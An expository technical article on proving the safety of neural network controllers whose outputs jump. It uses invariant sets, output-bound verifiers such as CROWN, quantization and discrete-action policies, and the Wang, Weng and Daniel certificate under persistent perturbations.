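# Positively invariant sets for certifying discontinuous neural network controllers

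## Feedback loops, invariant sets and why jumps in the policy do not matter

A positively invariant set is a set of states that a system never leaves once it is inside. For example, a thermostat turns a heater either on or off, so the room's temperature never settles at one value, but it stays within a band of a degree or two unless the weather is extreme. That band is positively invariant even though the heater switches abruptly.

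The same holds when a neural network takes the thermostat's place. Many proofs about neural network controllers rely on a limit on how fast the output can change with the input, so they fail if the output can jump. A proof by invariant set depends only on where the system goes next. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) describe someone who might want such a proof, a certification authority that has to judge a vendor's finished controller without retraining it.

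### The loop and its perturbations

The plant is the physical system under control, or its mathematical model. Its state $x$ lists the quantities that determine what happens next. For a cart with a pole balanced on top, these are the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. At each time step, sensors deliver a measurement $y$, and the policy $\pi$, here a neural network, turns it into a control action $u = \pi(y)$. The action moves the plant to a new state, which produces the next measurement. The plant and policy together form the closed loop. A controller's mistake at one step therefore changes its input at the next, which does not happen with an image classifier.

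Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, the central work on certifying discontinuous policies in this way, use a linear plant in discrete time. Leaving out their term for modelling error, it reads

$$x[t+1] = A\,x[t] + B\,u[t] + B_w\,w[t], \qquad y[t] = C\,x[t] + D_w\,w[t].$$

The perturbation $w$ pushes the state through $B_w$ and corrupts the measurement through $D_w$. Each of its components stays below a known size, but it can act at every step forever, in the worst possible order, so it is called a persistent perturbation. Some of the older theory instead limits the perturbation's total energy, which forces it to die away and therefore excludes a constant sensor bias or an attacker who never stops.

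The policy in this model depends only on the current measurement, but a policy that uses the last few measurements fits the same form once the state includes them. Wang and colleagues want to certify that the state, the measurement and the action all stay within limits chosen by the user, at every time $t \ge 0$ and for every allowed perturbation. For the argument below, we can substitute the policy into the plant and write the whole loop as one function, $x[t+1] = f(x[t], w[t])$.

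### Kinks and jumps

A function is continuous at a point if inputs close enough to the point give outputs as close as one likes to the output there. It is differentiable at the point if it also has a well-defined slope (a gradient, or a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian if there are several outputs). The Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity over a whole region. It is the smallest $K$ for which

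$$\|\pi(a) - \pi(b)\| \le K\,\|a - b\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs $a$ and $b$, in other words the largest ratio of output change to input change.

Most control policies of this kind consist of layers that apply a linear map, add a constant and then apply ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, to each component. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a ReLU network has kinks, but it still has a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists ReLU's constant as 1. The constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts, so multiplying the layers' constants gives a finite bound for any network with finite weights, though often a very loose one.

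A certificate built on Lipschitz constants can handle a ReLU policy even though the policy is not differentiable at its kinks. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, recall that a ReLU network is differentiable everywhere except on a set of zero volume, and that its Lipschitz constant equals the supremum of the gradient's norm over the points where the gradient exists. For example, $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has no derivative at 0, but its slope is $-1$ or $1$ everywhere else, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

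Suppose the policy's output jumps by a fixed amount $J$ as the input crosses a threshold. For two inputs a distance $h$ apart, one on each side, the ratio of output change to input distance is about $J/h$, which grows without limit as $h$ shrinks. The policy therefore has no Lipschitz constant on any region that contains the threshold. The largest gradient gives the Lipschitz constant only if that constant exists, and gradients alone can't show whether it does. For example, a policy whose output moves in steps has slope zero wherever its slope is defined, just as a constant policy does.

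Wang and colleagues list quantization, digitalization, switching logic and defences against attack as sources of discontinuous or non-differentiable policies. Quantization means rounding to discrete levels. Papadopoulos, Terraneo and colleagues (2017) point out in *Switched control for quantized feedback systems* that any digital implementation rounds both its measurements and its commands. Rounding to the nearest whole number introduces an error of at most one half, but it creates a jump of size one at every threshold. Designers can often neglect quantization when the levels are finely spaced, but not when the hardware offers only a few. Ferrante and Valmorbida (2022), in *Stability Analysis of a Class of Discontinuous Discrete-Time Systems*, study the extreme case, in which each actuator is either off or at one fixed level.

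A discrete-action policy jumps for a different reason. The network scores each available action, and the controller carries out the one with the highest score. The scores may vary smoothly with the state, but the action changes abruptly when one score overtakes another. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) analyses a highway car of this kind, whose network chooses between braking, idling and accelerating. One remedy the paper discusses for unsafe choices is a monitor that checks each action while the car is driving and switches to a fallback controller if the action fails the check. Because of this switching, the combined controller may not be smooth even if the network and the fallback both are.

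The defences may remove the gradient on purpose. An attacker looking for a small, damaging change to the input usually follows the gradient. Adding a rounding step, for instance, makes the gradient zero, so the attacker has no direction to follow. Researchers call such gradients obfuscated. They obstruct gradient-based proofs of safety as well as gradient-based attacks.

### The one-step test

Wang and colleagues take their definition from Hassan Khalil's textbook *Nonlinear Systems*. A set $M$ is positively invariant for the system $x[t+1] = f(x[t])$ if $x[0] \in M$ implies $x[t] \in M$ for all $t \ge 0$. With a perturbation in the loop, $M$ is robustly positively invariant if the same implication holds for every allowed sequence $w[0], w[1], w[2], \dots$

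As it stands, the definition is about infinitely many time steps and, in the robust case, infinitely many perturbation sequences. Nobody can check it by simulation. In discrete time, however, a single step is enough. Let $W$ be the set of allowed values of $w$, and collect every state that the loop can reach in one step from $M$:

$$F(M) = \{\, f(x, w) : x \in M,\ w \in W \,\}.$$

$F(M)$ is the image of $M$. $M$ passes the one-step test if $F(M) \subseteq M$, that is, if every state in $M$ has its next state in $M$, whatever the perturbation.

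If the test succeeds, $M$ is robustly positively invariant, which we can prove by induction. The trajectory starts in $M$ by assumption. If $x[t]$ lies in $M$, then $x[t+1] = f(x[t], w[t])$ lies in $F(M)$, because $w[t]$ is an allowed value, and so it lies in $M$. Every later state therefore lies in $M$. Song and colleagues make the same argument by treating the state after one step as a new initial state and repeating.

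The proof uses only where $f$ sends the set $M$. It never compares the outputs for neighbouring inputs, as a slope or Lipschitz constant does, so the induction holds even if $f$ has any number of kinks or jumps. Ferrante and Valmorbida remark that jumps cause no major technical trouble in discrete-time systems but do in continuous time. The motion of a real plant between time steps needs a separate argument.

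In a toy example from Prebet and colleagues, a car at position $p > 0$ must never reach zero. At least once every $T$ seconds, its controller picks a velocity $v$, which takes effect at once. If every choice satisfies $p + Tv > 0$, the car's position is still positive when the next choice comes, so $p > 0$ always holds. The proof does not depend on how $v$ varies with $p$, so the controller could be a lookup table or a coin toss between permitted velocities.

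The one-step test is also exact, because if $M$ is robustly positively invariant, every state that starts in $M$ is still in $M$ after one step. Verification can still fail if a tool can only enclose the image $F(M)$ in a larger set, or if $M$ is the wrong candidate.

To get from invariance to safety, let $U$ be the set of unsafe states, such as those in which the pole has fallen over. If $M$ is robustly positively invariant and shares no state with $U$, then no trajectory that starts in $M$ ever enters $U$. This is a stronger kind of statement than many verification tools aim for. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, the definition of the system under study includes a fixed number of steps $T$, and the safety question covers those steps only. A proof of that kind suits a parking manoeuvre. For a plant that runs for months it leaves open what happens at step $T+1$. Prebet and colleagues,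 who prove by an inductive invariant that a car which respects certain limits on its actions avoids collisions, stress that their guarantee does not depend on the length of the trip. (The two networks they examined did not always respect the limits, and the analysis found where.)

Every loop that stays safe forever has an invariant set that can certify its safety. If every trajectory from some initial state stays safe under every allowed perturbation, then the set of all states these trajectories visit contains no unsafe state. This set is also robustly positively invariant, because one more step from a visited state leads to another visited state. The tutorial page *Set Invariance and Constrained Control* states the corresponding result for when the designer can still choose the control action, which is that the system can respect its constraints at all times under bounded disturbances if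 and only if the state lies in a robust controlled invariant set. An invariant set may have a shape that nobody can write down, so the practical difficulty is finding one simple enough to check.

### A policy with one jump

A plant with a single state shows all of this in numbers. Take

$$x[t+1] = 1.2\,x[t] + u[t] + w[t], \qquad u = -0.5\,\mathrm{sign}(x), \qquad |w| \le 0.3,$$

where $\mathrm{sign}(x)$ is 1 for positive $x$, $-1$ for negative $x$ and 0 at zero. Left alone, the plant is unstable: without control, any deviation grows by a fifth at each step. The policy always pushes back towards zero, and always with the same force.

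The interval $[-1, 1]$ is robustly positively invariant. For $x$ in $(0, 1]$ the policy outputs $-0.5$, so $1.2x + u$ lies between $-0.5$ and $0.7$. By symmetry, it lies between $-0.7$ and $0.5$ for negative states, and zero stays at zero. The image before perturbation is therefore $[-0.7, 0.7]$, and a perturbation of at most 0.3 widens it to exactly $[-1, 1]$. The tie-breaking rule at the jump makes no difference, because any value of $u(0)$ from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ gives the same image.

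This policy has no Lipschitz constant on any interval around 0. The inputs $h$ and $-h$ are $2h$ apart and their outputs differ by 1, so the ratio is $1/(2h)$, which is 500 at $h = 0.001$ and grows without bound as $h$ shrinks. The weaker requirement $|u| \le K|x|$ also fails for every $K$, at all non-zero states with $|x| < 0.5/K$.

The jump does affect which sets pass the test. The smaller interval $[-0.4, 0.4]$ fails even with no perturbation. The plant moves its end points to states inside the interval (0.4 moves to $-0.02$, for example), but it moves the state 0.001 to $-0.4988$, which is outside. The test therefore has to cover every state in a candidate set, not just the boundary or a sample of points. States next to a jump often determine whether the set passes.

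The same calculation shows that the policy keeps the loop bounded but does not make the origin stable. Boundedness means that the state stays within known limits forever. An equilibrium is stable if trajectories stay within any chosen distance of it whenever they start close enough, and asymptotically stable if those trajectories also converge to it. With $w = 0$ the origin is an equilibrium here, because $\mathrm{sign}(0) = 0$. From 0.001, however, the next states are roughly $-0.499$, $-0.099$, $0.382$, $-0.042$ and $0.450$. Any nonzero start close to the origin leads to a next state of about 0.5 in size, so the origin is not stable.

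Rounding produces this behaviour in ordinary engineering too. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite an older result about unstable plants whose controller receives only measurements rounded to a fixed resolution. No control strategy can make all trajectories of such a plant converge to zero, and the best possible outcome is convergence to an invariant set around zero. They also simulate a plant that adds up its inputs, with a constant disturbance of 1.2 and a standard controller that would remove the error completely if nothing were rounded. A whole-number command cannot cancel 1.2. The remainder accumulates undetected until the rounded error jumps to the next level and the controller reacts, and the rounded error ends up alternating between $-1$ and $1$ indefinitely. Their modified controller halves this excursion, and they prove the improvement with an invariant set.

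A jump in the policy does not always rule out stability. Ferrante and Valmorbida give conditions, checkable by convex optimization, under which on-off control of a linear plant brings every trajectory to the origin exponentially fast. They also warn that vanishingly small perturbations may destroy stability in discontinuous systems. Wang and colleagues certify only boundedness. They argue that this loses little, because under a persistent perturbation even a stable loop keeps deviating from its equilibrium by some finite amount. That is fair while the perturbation lasts, but once it stops, an asymptotically stable loop settles at its equilibrium, while one that is only bounded may keep chattering indefinitely.

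How large a perturbation can the sign policy withstand? Write $\bar w$ for the bound on $|w|$ and consider the interval $|x| \le c$. Two kinds of state threaten to leave it. States just beside zero jump to almost 0.5 in size, which requires $0.5 + \bar w \le c$. States at the edge move to $1.2c - 0.5$, which requires $1.2c - 0.5 + \bar w \le c$. Together,

$$\bar w \le c - 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar w \le 0.5 - 0.2c.$$

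The first limit rises with $c$ and the second falls, so the best choice is where they meet, at $c = 5/6$, which gives $\bar w = 1/3$. For $\bar w = 0.3$ the two conditions allow any $c$ from 0.8 to 1, so $[-1, 1]$ is the largest interval of this kind. It tolerates a smaller disturbance than $|x| \le 5/6$ does because the plant's instability pushes the state outward more strongly further from the origin.

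No bounded set of any shape is positively invariant when $\bar w$ exceeds $1/3$. Take $\bar w = 0.35$. From $x = 0.001$, a perturbation of $-0.35$ sends the state to about $-0.849$. The plant's growth and the same perturbation then outweigh the policy's push of 0.5, so the state moves to $-0.869$, $-0.892$, $-0.921$ and continues to diverge. An adversary can also bring any state that has not yet escaped close to zero within a few steps and then do the same, so the limit of $1/3$ is a property of the loop and does not depend on the choice of intervals.

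The hand calculation used the fact that $u$ is negative exactly when $x$ is positive. Suppose a tool reported only that $|u| \le 0.5$ everywhere on $[-1, 1]$. The bound on the next state would then be $1.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2$, and the test would fail on a set that is in fact invariant. It would also fail on every other interval $[-c, c]$, because $1.2c$ already exceeds $c$. Nobody can split a trained network at its jumps by hand, so the outcome of the one-step test depends on how much a tool can prove about the policy's output over a region and how it combines that output with the motion of the plant.

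## Bounding what the policy can output over a region

The one-step test needs only one fact about the network, which is a range that contains the policy's action for every measurement in a given region. Wang and colleagues write it as

$$|\pi(y)| \le \bar u \quad \text{for all} \quad |y| \le \bar y,$$

where $\bar y$ and $\bar u$ list one limit for each component of the measurement and the action. A proven range of this kind is an output bound. A tool that proves one for a network on its own, outside the loop, is a static verifier.

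An output bound must be sound, meaning that no measurement in the region produces an action outside it, but it may be wider than the true range. Most static verifiers came from work on image classifiers, where the region is all images close to a given one. Wang and colleagues' method can use any of these verifiers, and one with tighter bounds gives a stronger certificate.

### Interval and linear bounds on two neurons

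Take the policy

$$\pi(y) = 0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(y + 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - 0.5), \qquad -1 \le y \le 1.$$

This policy is a continuous version of the sign policy. It outputs $0.5$ for $y < -0.5$, $-0.5$ for $y > 0.5$, and $-y$ in between, so its true range is $[-0.5, 0.5]$.

Interval propagation passes the end points of the region through the network layer by layer. The inputs to the two neurons lie in $[-0.5, 1.5]$ and $[-1.5, 0.5]$, so their outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie in $[0, 1.5]$ and $[0, 0.5]$. The action $0.5 - h_1 + h_2$ therefore lies in $[-1, 1]$, which is twice as wide as the true range. The upper limit of 1 requires both $h_1 = 0$, which needs $y \le -0.5$, and $h_2 = 0.5$, which needs $y = 1$. Interval propagation does not account for both neurons having the same input, and in a deep network the resulting error builds up from layer to layer.

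Linear bounds keep the dependence on the input. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a widely used version called CROWN. Suppose a neuron's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $r > 0$. Then two straight lines enclose its output:

$$a z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{r}{r - l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

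The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line can have any slope $a$ from 0 to 1. CROWN takes $a = 1$ if $r \ge |l|$ and $a = 0$ otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the graph. If the interval doesn't contain zero in its interior, the ReLU is either $z$ or $0$ on the whole interval, so the bounds are exact.

CROWN then works backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight in front of it, until the bound is a linear function of the network's input. The largest value of a linear function over a box has a simple formula, so the method needs no optimization solver. In the example, the first neuron has weight $-1$, so an upper bound on the action uses its lower line and the second neuron's upper line:

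$$\pi(y) \le 0.5 - (y + 0.5) + 0.25\,(y + 1) = 0.25 - 0.75\,y.$$

The corresponding lower bound is $-0.25 - 0.75\,y$.

The upper line reaches 1 at $y = -1$, so the range is still $[-1, 1]$. CROWN's rule minimizes an area at each neuron, which does not necessarily minimize the error at the output. With $a = 0.25$ for the first neuron, the upper line is flat at $0.625$, and with $a = 0.75$ for the second, the lower line is flat at $-0.625$. An extension called α-CROWN searches for such slopes by gradient ascent, using the gradient of the bound with respect to $a$, without using the policy's derivative. Every $a$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the bound is still correct, though loose, if the search is unsuccessful.

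Tilted lines that bound the policy's output can be more useful than the narrowest range. For the plant $x[t+1] = 1.2\,x[t] + u[t] + w[t]$ with $|w| \le 0.3$, knowing only that $u$ lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$ is not enough for $[-1, 1]$ to pass the one-step test, as with the sign policy. The tilted lines place $1.2x + u$ between $0.45x - 0.25$ and $0.45x + 0.25$, which keeps it within $0.7$ of zero on $[-1, 1]$, so the interval passes. The range omits the fact that the policy pushes against the deviation, which the tilt captures.

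For a network with $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, CROWN's running time grows as $m^2 n^3$. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues used it to bound the outputs of networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

### Branch and bound, and exact encoding

If a bound is too loose, the verifier can cut the region into pieces and bound each piece separately. Suppose it cuts the example at $y = 0$. On $[0, 1]$ the first neuron's input is always positive, so its ReLU is exactly linear. The action is then $-y + h_2$, and the lines for $h_2$ give the range $[-0.5, 0]$. On $[-1, 0]$ the second neuron always outputs zero, and a suitable slope for the first gives the range $[0, 0.5]$. Together these give $[-0.5, 0.5]$, which is the exact range over the whole region.

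Branch and bound repeats this, cutting whichever pieces remain undecided, until the bounds are good enough or time runs out. Cutting the input region works well for a few inputs, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Branch and bound can instead split on a neuron, with one case where its input is positive and one where it is negative, so that its ReLU is linear in each. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines both kinds of splitting with optimized slopes and runs on graphics processors. Its β-CROWN component accounts for the condition that a neuron's input is positive when computing the bounds. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the tool also has an exact mode for smaller networks, based on mixed-integer programming.

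The exact encoding gives each undecided neuron a variable $d$ that is either 0 or 1, and describes the neuron's output $h$ by four inequalities:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le r\,d, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - d).$$

The inequalities force $h = z$ with $z \ge 0$ when $d = 1$, and $h = 0$ with $z \le 0$ when $d = 0$. An optimization solver then finds the largest and smallest possible actions. The two neurons in the example give four combinations of $d$. The solver discards the one with the first neuron off and the second on, because it would need both $y \le -0.5$ and $y \ge 0.5$. The other three correspond to the policy's three linear pieces, over which the smallest and largest actions are exactly $-0.5$ and $0.5$. If we let $d$ take any value between 0 and 1, the largest $h$ that the inequalities allow lies on CROWN's upper line, so CROWN in effect solves a relaxed version of the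 exact problem.

### Rounding

Let $Q$ round a number to the nearest multiple of a step $s$. $Q$ has jumps, but it is monotone: a larger input never gives a smaller output. So if a verifier has proved $L \le \pi(y) \le U$ for the network before rounding, then

$$Q(L) \le Q(\pi(y)) \le Q(U)$$

for every $y$ in the region. The verifier only has to round the two end points. Clipping a command to an actuator's limits is monotone as well, so the same rule covers it. If the action has several components, the rule applies to each of them.

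Rounding moves a number by at most half a step, so the rounded output also lies in $[L - s/2,\; U + s/2]$. With $s = 0.5$ and the bound $\pm 0.625$ from above, rounding the end points gives $\pm 0.5$, whereas adding half a step gives $\pm 0.875$. Rounding the end points never gives a worse bound, because $Q(U) \le U + s/2$. Here it also removes the looseness of the original bound, since the rounded policy's actual range is $-0.5$ to $0.5$. But rounding can also magnify looseness, as when a slightly worse bound of $\pm 0.76$ rounds to $\pm 1$.

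The half-step rule is useful because it works with linear bounds. Adding half a step to the tilted lines gives

$$-0.5 - 0.75\,y \;\le\; Q(\pi(y)) \;\le\; 0.5 - 0.75\,y.$$

The rounded policy has no Lipschitz constant on the region because it jumps, but the bound on its output still shows that the policy pushes against the deviation.

If every layer of the network rounds its result, interval propagation still works, because it can round the end points at each layer. Methods based on linear programming do much worse. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) explain in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that quantization turns a ReLU into a staircase whose number of flat steps grows exponentially with the number of bits. They instead translate the network's arithmetic bit by bit into logical formulas for a general-purpose solver, and use interval-style bounds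 to fix some variables in advance and reduce the number of bits in others. These bounds, together with the removal of redundant parts of the formula, made verification up to three orders of magnitude faster than earlier bit-exact tools. If a policy rounds only its final output, the verifier can avoid the problem by treating the network as continuous and rounding afterwards.

### Choosing from a list of actions

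To bound the output of a discrete-action policy over a region, the verifier finds every action that can win somewhere in the region and takes the union. Write $s_i(y)$ for the score of action $i$. The verifier can rule out action $i$ if some other action $j$ scores higher throughout the region, that is, if

$$\min_{y}\,\bigl(s_j(y) - s_i(y)\bigr) > 0.$$

A verifier should bound the difference between two actions' scores directly instead of comparing their separate ranges. Suppose the scores are $h + 1$ and $h$, where $h$ is a hidden neuron with values between 0 and 3. The ranges $[1, 4]$ and $[0, 3]$ overlap, but the difference is always 1, so the policy never chooses the action with score $h$. Zhang and colleagues compute the direct bound with almost no extra computation by replacing the last layer's weights with the difference between the two actions' weights.

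Comparing actions in pairs is sound but can keep actions that the controller never chooses in the region. An action may rank below one alternative in half of the region and below another in the other half, so that no single alternative outranks it everywhere. An exact solver resolves such cases by searching for a measurement at which the action ranks at least as high as all the others. The verifier must keep every tied action unless the controller's tie-breaking rule is known.

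*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can move forward, left or right, and whose distance sensors detect an obstacle straight ahead. The verifier takes a small box around the sensor readings to allow for noise, and checks that "forward" doesn't have the highest score anywhere in the box.

The same rule applies when a supervisor switches between several controllers. The output bound is then the union of the bounds for all the controllers it could choose in the region. Verification tools don't always support such switching directly. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition problem based on a database index in which one network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers handled this switch badly or not at all, so the problem's designers trained one larger network to replace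 the whole arrangement.

The union turns loose when the region straddles a switching boundary. The sign policy from before can be written with the score $y$ for the action $-0.5$ and the score $-y$ for the action $0.5$. Over the whole interval $[-1, 1]$ both actions can win, which gives only the bound that was too loose before. Now cut the interval into three cells:

| Cell | Possible actions | Range of the next state, with $\lvert w\rvert \le 0.3$ |
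|---|---|---|
| $[-1, -0.1]$ | $0.5$ | $[-1, 0.68]$ |
| $[-0.1, 0.1]$ | $-0.5$ and $0.5$ | $[-0.92, 0.92]$ |
| $[0.1, 1]$ | $-0.5$ | $[-0.68, 1]$ |

All three ranges lie in $[-1, 1]$, so the set passes. However finely we divide the set, some cell contains the boundary, and both actions remain possible there. This is harmless here because either action is acceptable close to zero. The middle cell could be as wide as $[-1/6, 1/6]$ before its range extended outside $[-1, 1]$.

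A straddling cell is a problem only if one of its possible actions could carry the state out of the set. With more state variables, though, the boundary is a surface that passes through many cells. If a verifier divides each of four variables into 100 parts, it has 100 million cells, and a single smooth boundary passes through roughly a million of them.

### Making the policy jump on purpose

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, round the measurement to a grid before it enters the network, so the policy computes $f(q(y))$ instead of $f(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the nearest grid point. Because the new policy is constant on each grid cell and jumps only between cells, they can verify any property of it by running the network on every grid point that the property concerns and checking the outputs. They need no bounds on the neurons, so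 the method works with any network architecture.

Jia and Rinard's test case was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had computed a table of scores for five advisories, then trained small networks to replace the table because it took gigabytes of storage. Jia and Rinard trained two such networks with five inputs each: the distance of the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Rounding the inputs to the points of the original table leaves $32 \times 41 \times 41 \times 4 \times 4 = 860{,}672$ possible inputs.

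They checked a property that usually takes verifiers especially long to verify, and compared their method with ReluVal, a verifier that splits the input region and analyses the neurons. Only 60 grid points fall within the property's region.

| Method | 5 hidden layers of 50 neurons | 7 hidden layers of 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, several processor cores | 0.622 s | 171 s |
| Enumeration of the 60 relevant points, one core | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
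| Enumeration of all 860,672 points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

The two proofs concern different policies, since ReluVal covered a continuous region of inputs to the original network and enumeration covered the rounded version. The results therefore favour changing the controller where the application permits it. Jia and Rinard argue that ACAS Xu permits it, because earlier simulations found that taking the nearest table entry gave effective advice. The change requires no retraining and slowed the network by about 2%. Enumeration can also run on the deployed software, which avoids any mismatch in floating-point arithmetic.

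The number of inputs limits where enumeration is practical. The larger network processed about a million grid points per second. At that rate, four inputs with 100 levels each would take under two minutes, but six would take more than eleven days. In a feedback loop, enumeration gives the exact action for each cell, but the plant can be in any state within the cell, so the one-step test still has to propagate the whole cell forward.

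### How hard verification is in the worst case

Deciding whether a ReLU network can produce an output in a given set is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but every known algorithm takes exponential time on the hardest cases. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) recall why in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*. Each input switches every ReLU either on or off. For a fixed on/off pattern, the network is linear, and linear programming quickly finds a matching input or shows that there is none. But there are up to $2^n$ patterns for $n$ neurons. Small groups of ReLUs can also imitate the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", so a fast verifier for all networks would solve every problem in NP quickly.

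Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers generally believe that PSPACE is larger than NP. Henzinger and colleagues concluded that quantization itself makes verification harder.

Alsmann and colleagues show that this conclusion is too strong. The complexity rises to PSPACE only when the property is in a logic about individual bits and the number of bits is part of the problem, written as an ordinary number. One million takes only seven digits to write, but it specifies values a million bits long, so even writing down a candidate input can take exponentially long. If the network already uses a known arithmetic, its inputs are short. One can guess an input, run the network and check the result, so the problem is NP-complete for both kinds of property.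 It also stays NP-complete if the number of bits is part of the problem but the property consists of linear inequalities.

Output ranges and comparisons between two scores are linear inequalities, and a deployed controller has a known number of bits, so rounding doesn't put verifying such a policy in a harder complexity class. The problem doesn't fall into an easier class either, because the networks in the hardness proof need only simple numbers such as 1 and ½, which even coarse arithmetic represents exactly. Jia and Rinard's quick enumeration is consistent with this, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

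### The tools in 2025 and 2026

In their survey, Marzari and colleagues call the verification of single decisions the "most mature class" of verification for reinforcement learning. Existing tools accept a trained policy directly, without a model of its environment. But the survey's authors also note that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the annual competition for static verifiers. It ranks seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses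 150, so a tool that sometimes reports false proofs is unlikely to do well.

The ACAS Xu networks, with 300 neurons each, are still among the test problems. Verifying their properties originally took seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. Large image classifiers remain difficult. In tests that Ladner and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Control policies often have only a few inputs, which makes splitting the region far more effective.

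Support for jumps inside the network is growing. PyRAT handles the floor function, which rounds down to a whole number, and the 2026 problems include traffic-sign classifiers whose internal values are only $-1$ or $1$. The cersyve problems are close to the one-step test. Each combines the plant's equations, the policy and a candidate safe set into a single network, and the verifier has to prove, over a whole bounded state space, that the candidate is forward invariant.

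## The certificate of Wang, Weng and Daniel

A verifier can prove that a policy's action stays within $\pm\bar u$ as long as the measurement stays within $\pm\bar y$. But the measurement depends on the plant's motion, which depends on the action. Wang and colleagues resolve this circularity by checking that actions, perturbations and modelling errors of the assumed sizes can't push the measurement outside $\pm\bar y$.

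Wang, Weng and Daniel published the result twice. The conference version is *Neural Network Control Policy Verification With Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2020). Its abstract describes the same kind of condition and algorithm as the 2019 version. The 2019 abstract mentions that the policy need not be continuous or differentiable, while the 2020 abstract mentions only continuity. Only the wording differs, because a method that works without continuity also works without differentiability.

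### The model

In the 2019 version, the plant is the linear one from before, with a term $B_\delta\,\delta[t]$ for modelling error added to the equation for $x[t+1]$. The measurement is still $y[t] = C\,x[t] + D_w\,w[t]$. The plant also has a second output:

$$\alpha[t] = C_\alpha\,x[t] + D_{\alpha w}\,w[t] + D_{\alpha u}\,u[t].$$

The new signals $\alpha$ and $\delta$ account for the difference between the model and the real system. An uncertainty block $\Delta$ receives $\alpha$, which contains the quantities the modelling error depends on, and returns the error $\delta$. For example, suppose the model of a plant is $x[t+1] = 0.5\,x[t] + u[t] + w[t]$, but the true coefficient of $x[t]$ could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55 and could drift over time. Then $\alpha = x$, and $\delta = \theta x$ for some unknown $\theta$ with $|\theta| \le 0.05$.

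The block may have memory, so $\delta[t]$ can depend on earlier values of $\alpha$. The policy is memoryless, with $u[t] = \pi(y[t])$. The perturbation satisfies $|w[t]| \le \bar w$ at every step, where absolute values and inequalities between vectors apply componentwise. The state starts at $x[0] = 0$.

The basic theorem also requires a stable plant, which means every eigenvalue of $A$ has absolute value below 1, so the plant returns to rest if left alone. For an unstable plant, such as a cart balancing a pole, one first has to move a linear part of the policy into the plant.

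The current action does not affect the current measurement, and the current $\delta$ affects neither $y$ nor $\alpha$ until the next step. Within one time step, the signals therefore follow from one another in the order $y$, $u$, $\alpha$, $\delta$, which is also the order used in the proof.

### Adding up the plant's responses

Because the plant is linear and starts at zero, its state is a weighted sum of everything that has acted on it:

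$$x[t] = \sum_{k=1}^{t} A^{k-1}\bigl(B\,u[t-k] + B_w\,w[t-k] + B_\delta\,\delta[t-k]\bigr).$$

The matrix $A^{k-1}B$ gives the effect of a unit pulse of action on the state $k$ steps later. The sequence of these matrices is the plant's impulse response from $u$ to $x$, written $\Phi_{xu}[k]$. Every other pair of signals also has an impulse response. For instance, the response from action to measurement is $\Phi_{yu}[k] = C A^{k-1} B$. The response from perturbation to measurement begins with $\Phi_{yw}[0] = D_w$, because a perturbation can corrupt the measurement immediately.

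Wang and colleagues then define

$$\mathrm{abs}(\Phi) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} |\Phi[k]|,$$

where $|\Phi[k]|$ is the matrix of absolute values of the entries. If the action never exceeds $\bar u$, its total contribution to the measurement never exceeds $\mathrm{abs}(\Phi_{yu})\,\bar u$. The sum is finite because the powers of $A$ shrink geometrically in a stable plant.

The absolute values have to go inside the sum because the adversary chooses the sequence of perturbations. For example, the system $x[t+1] = -0.5\,x[t] + w[t]$ with $|w| \le 1$ has impulse response $1, -0.5, 0.25, \dots$, which sums to $2/3$. A constant perturbation of 1 drives the state towards $2/3$, but one that alternates between 1 and $-1$ drives its magnitude towards 2, the sum of the absolute values.

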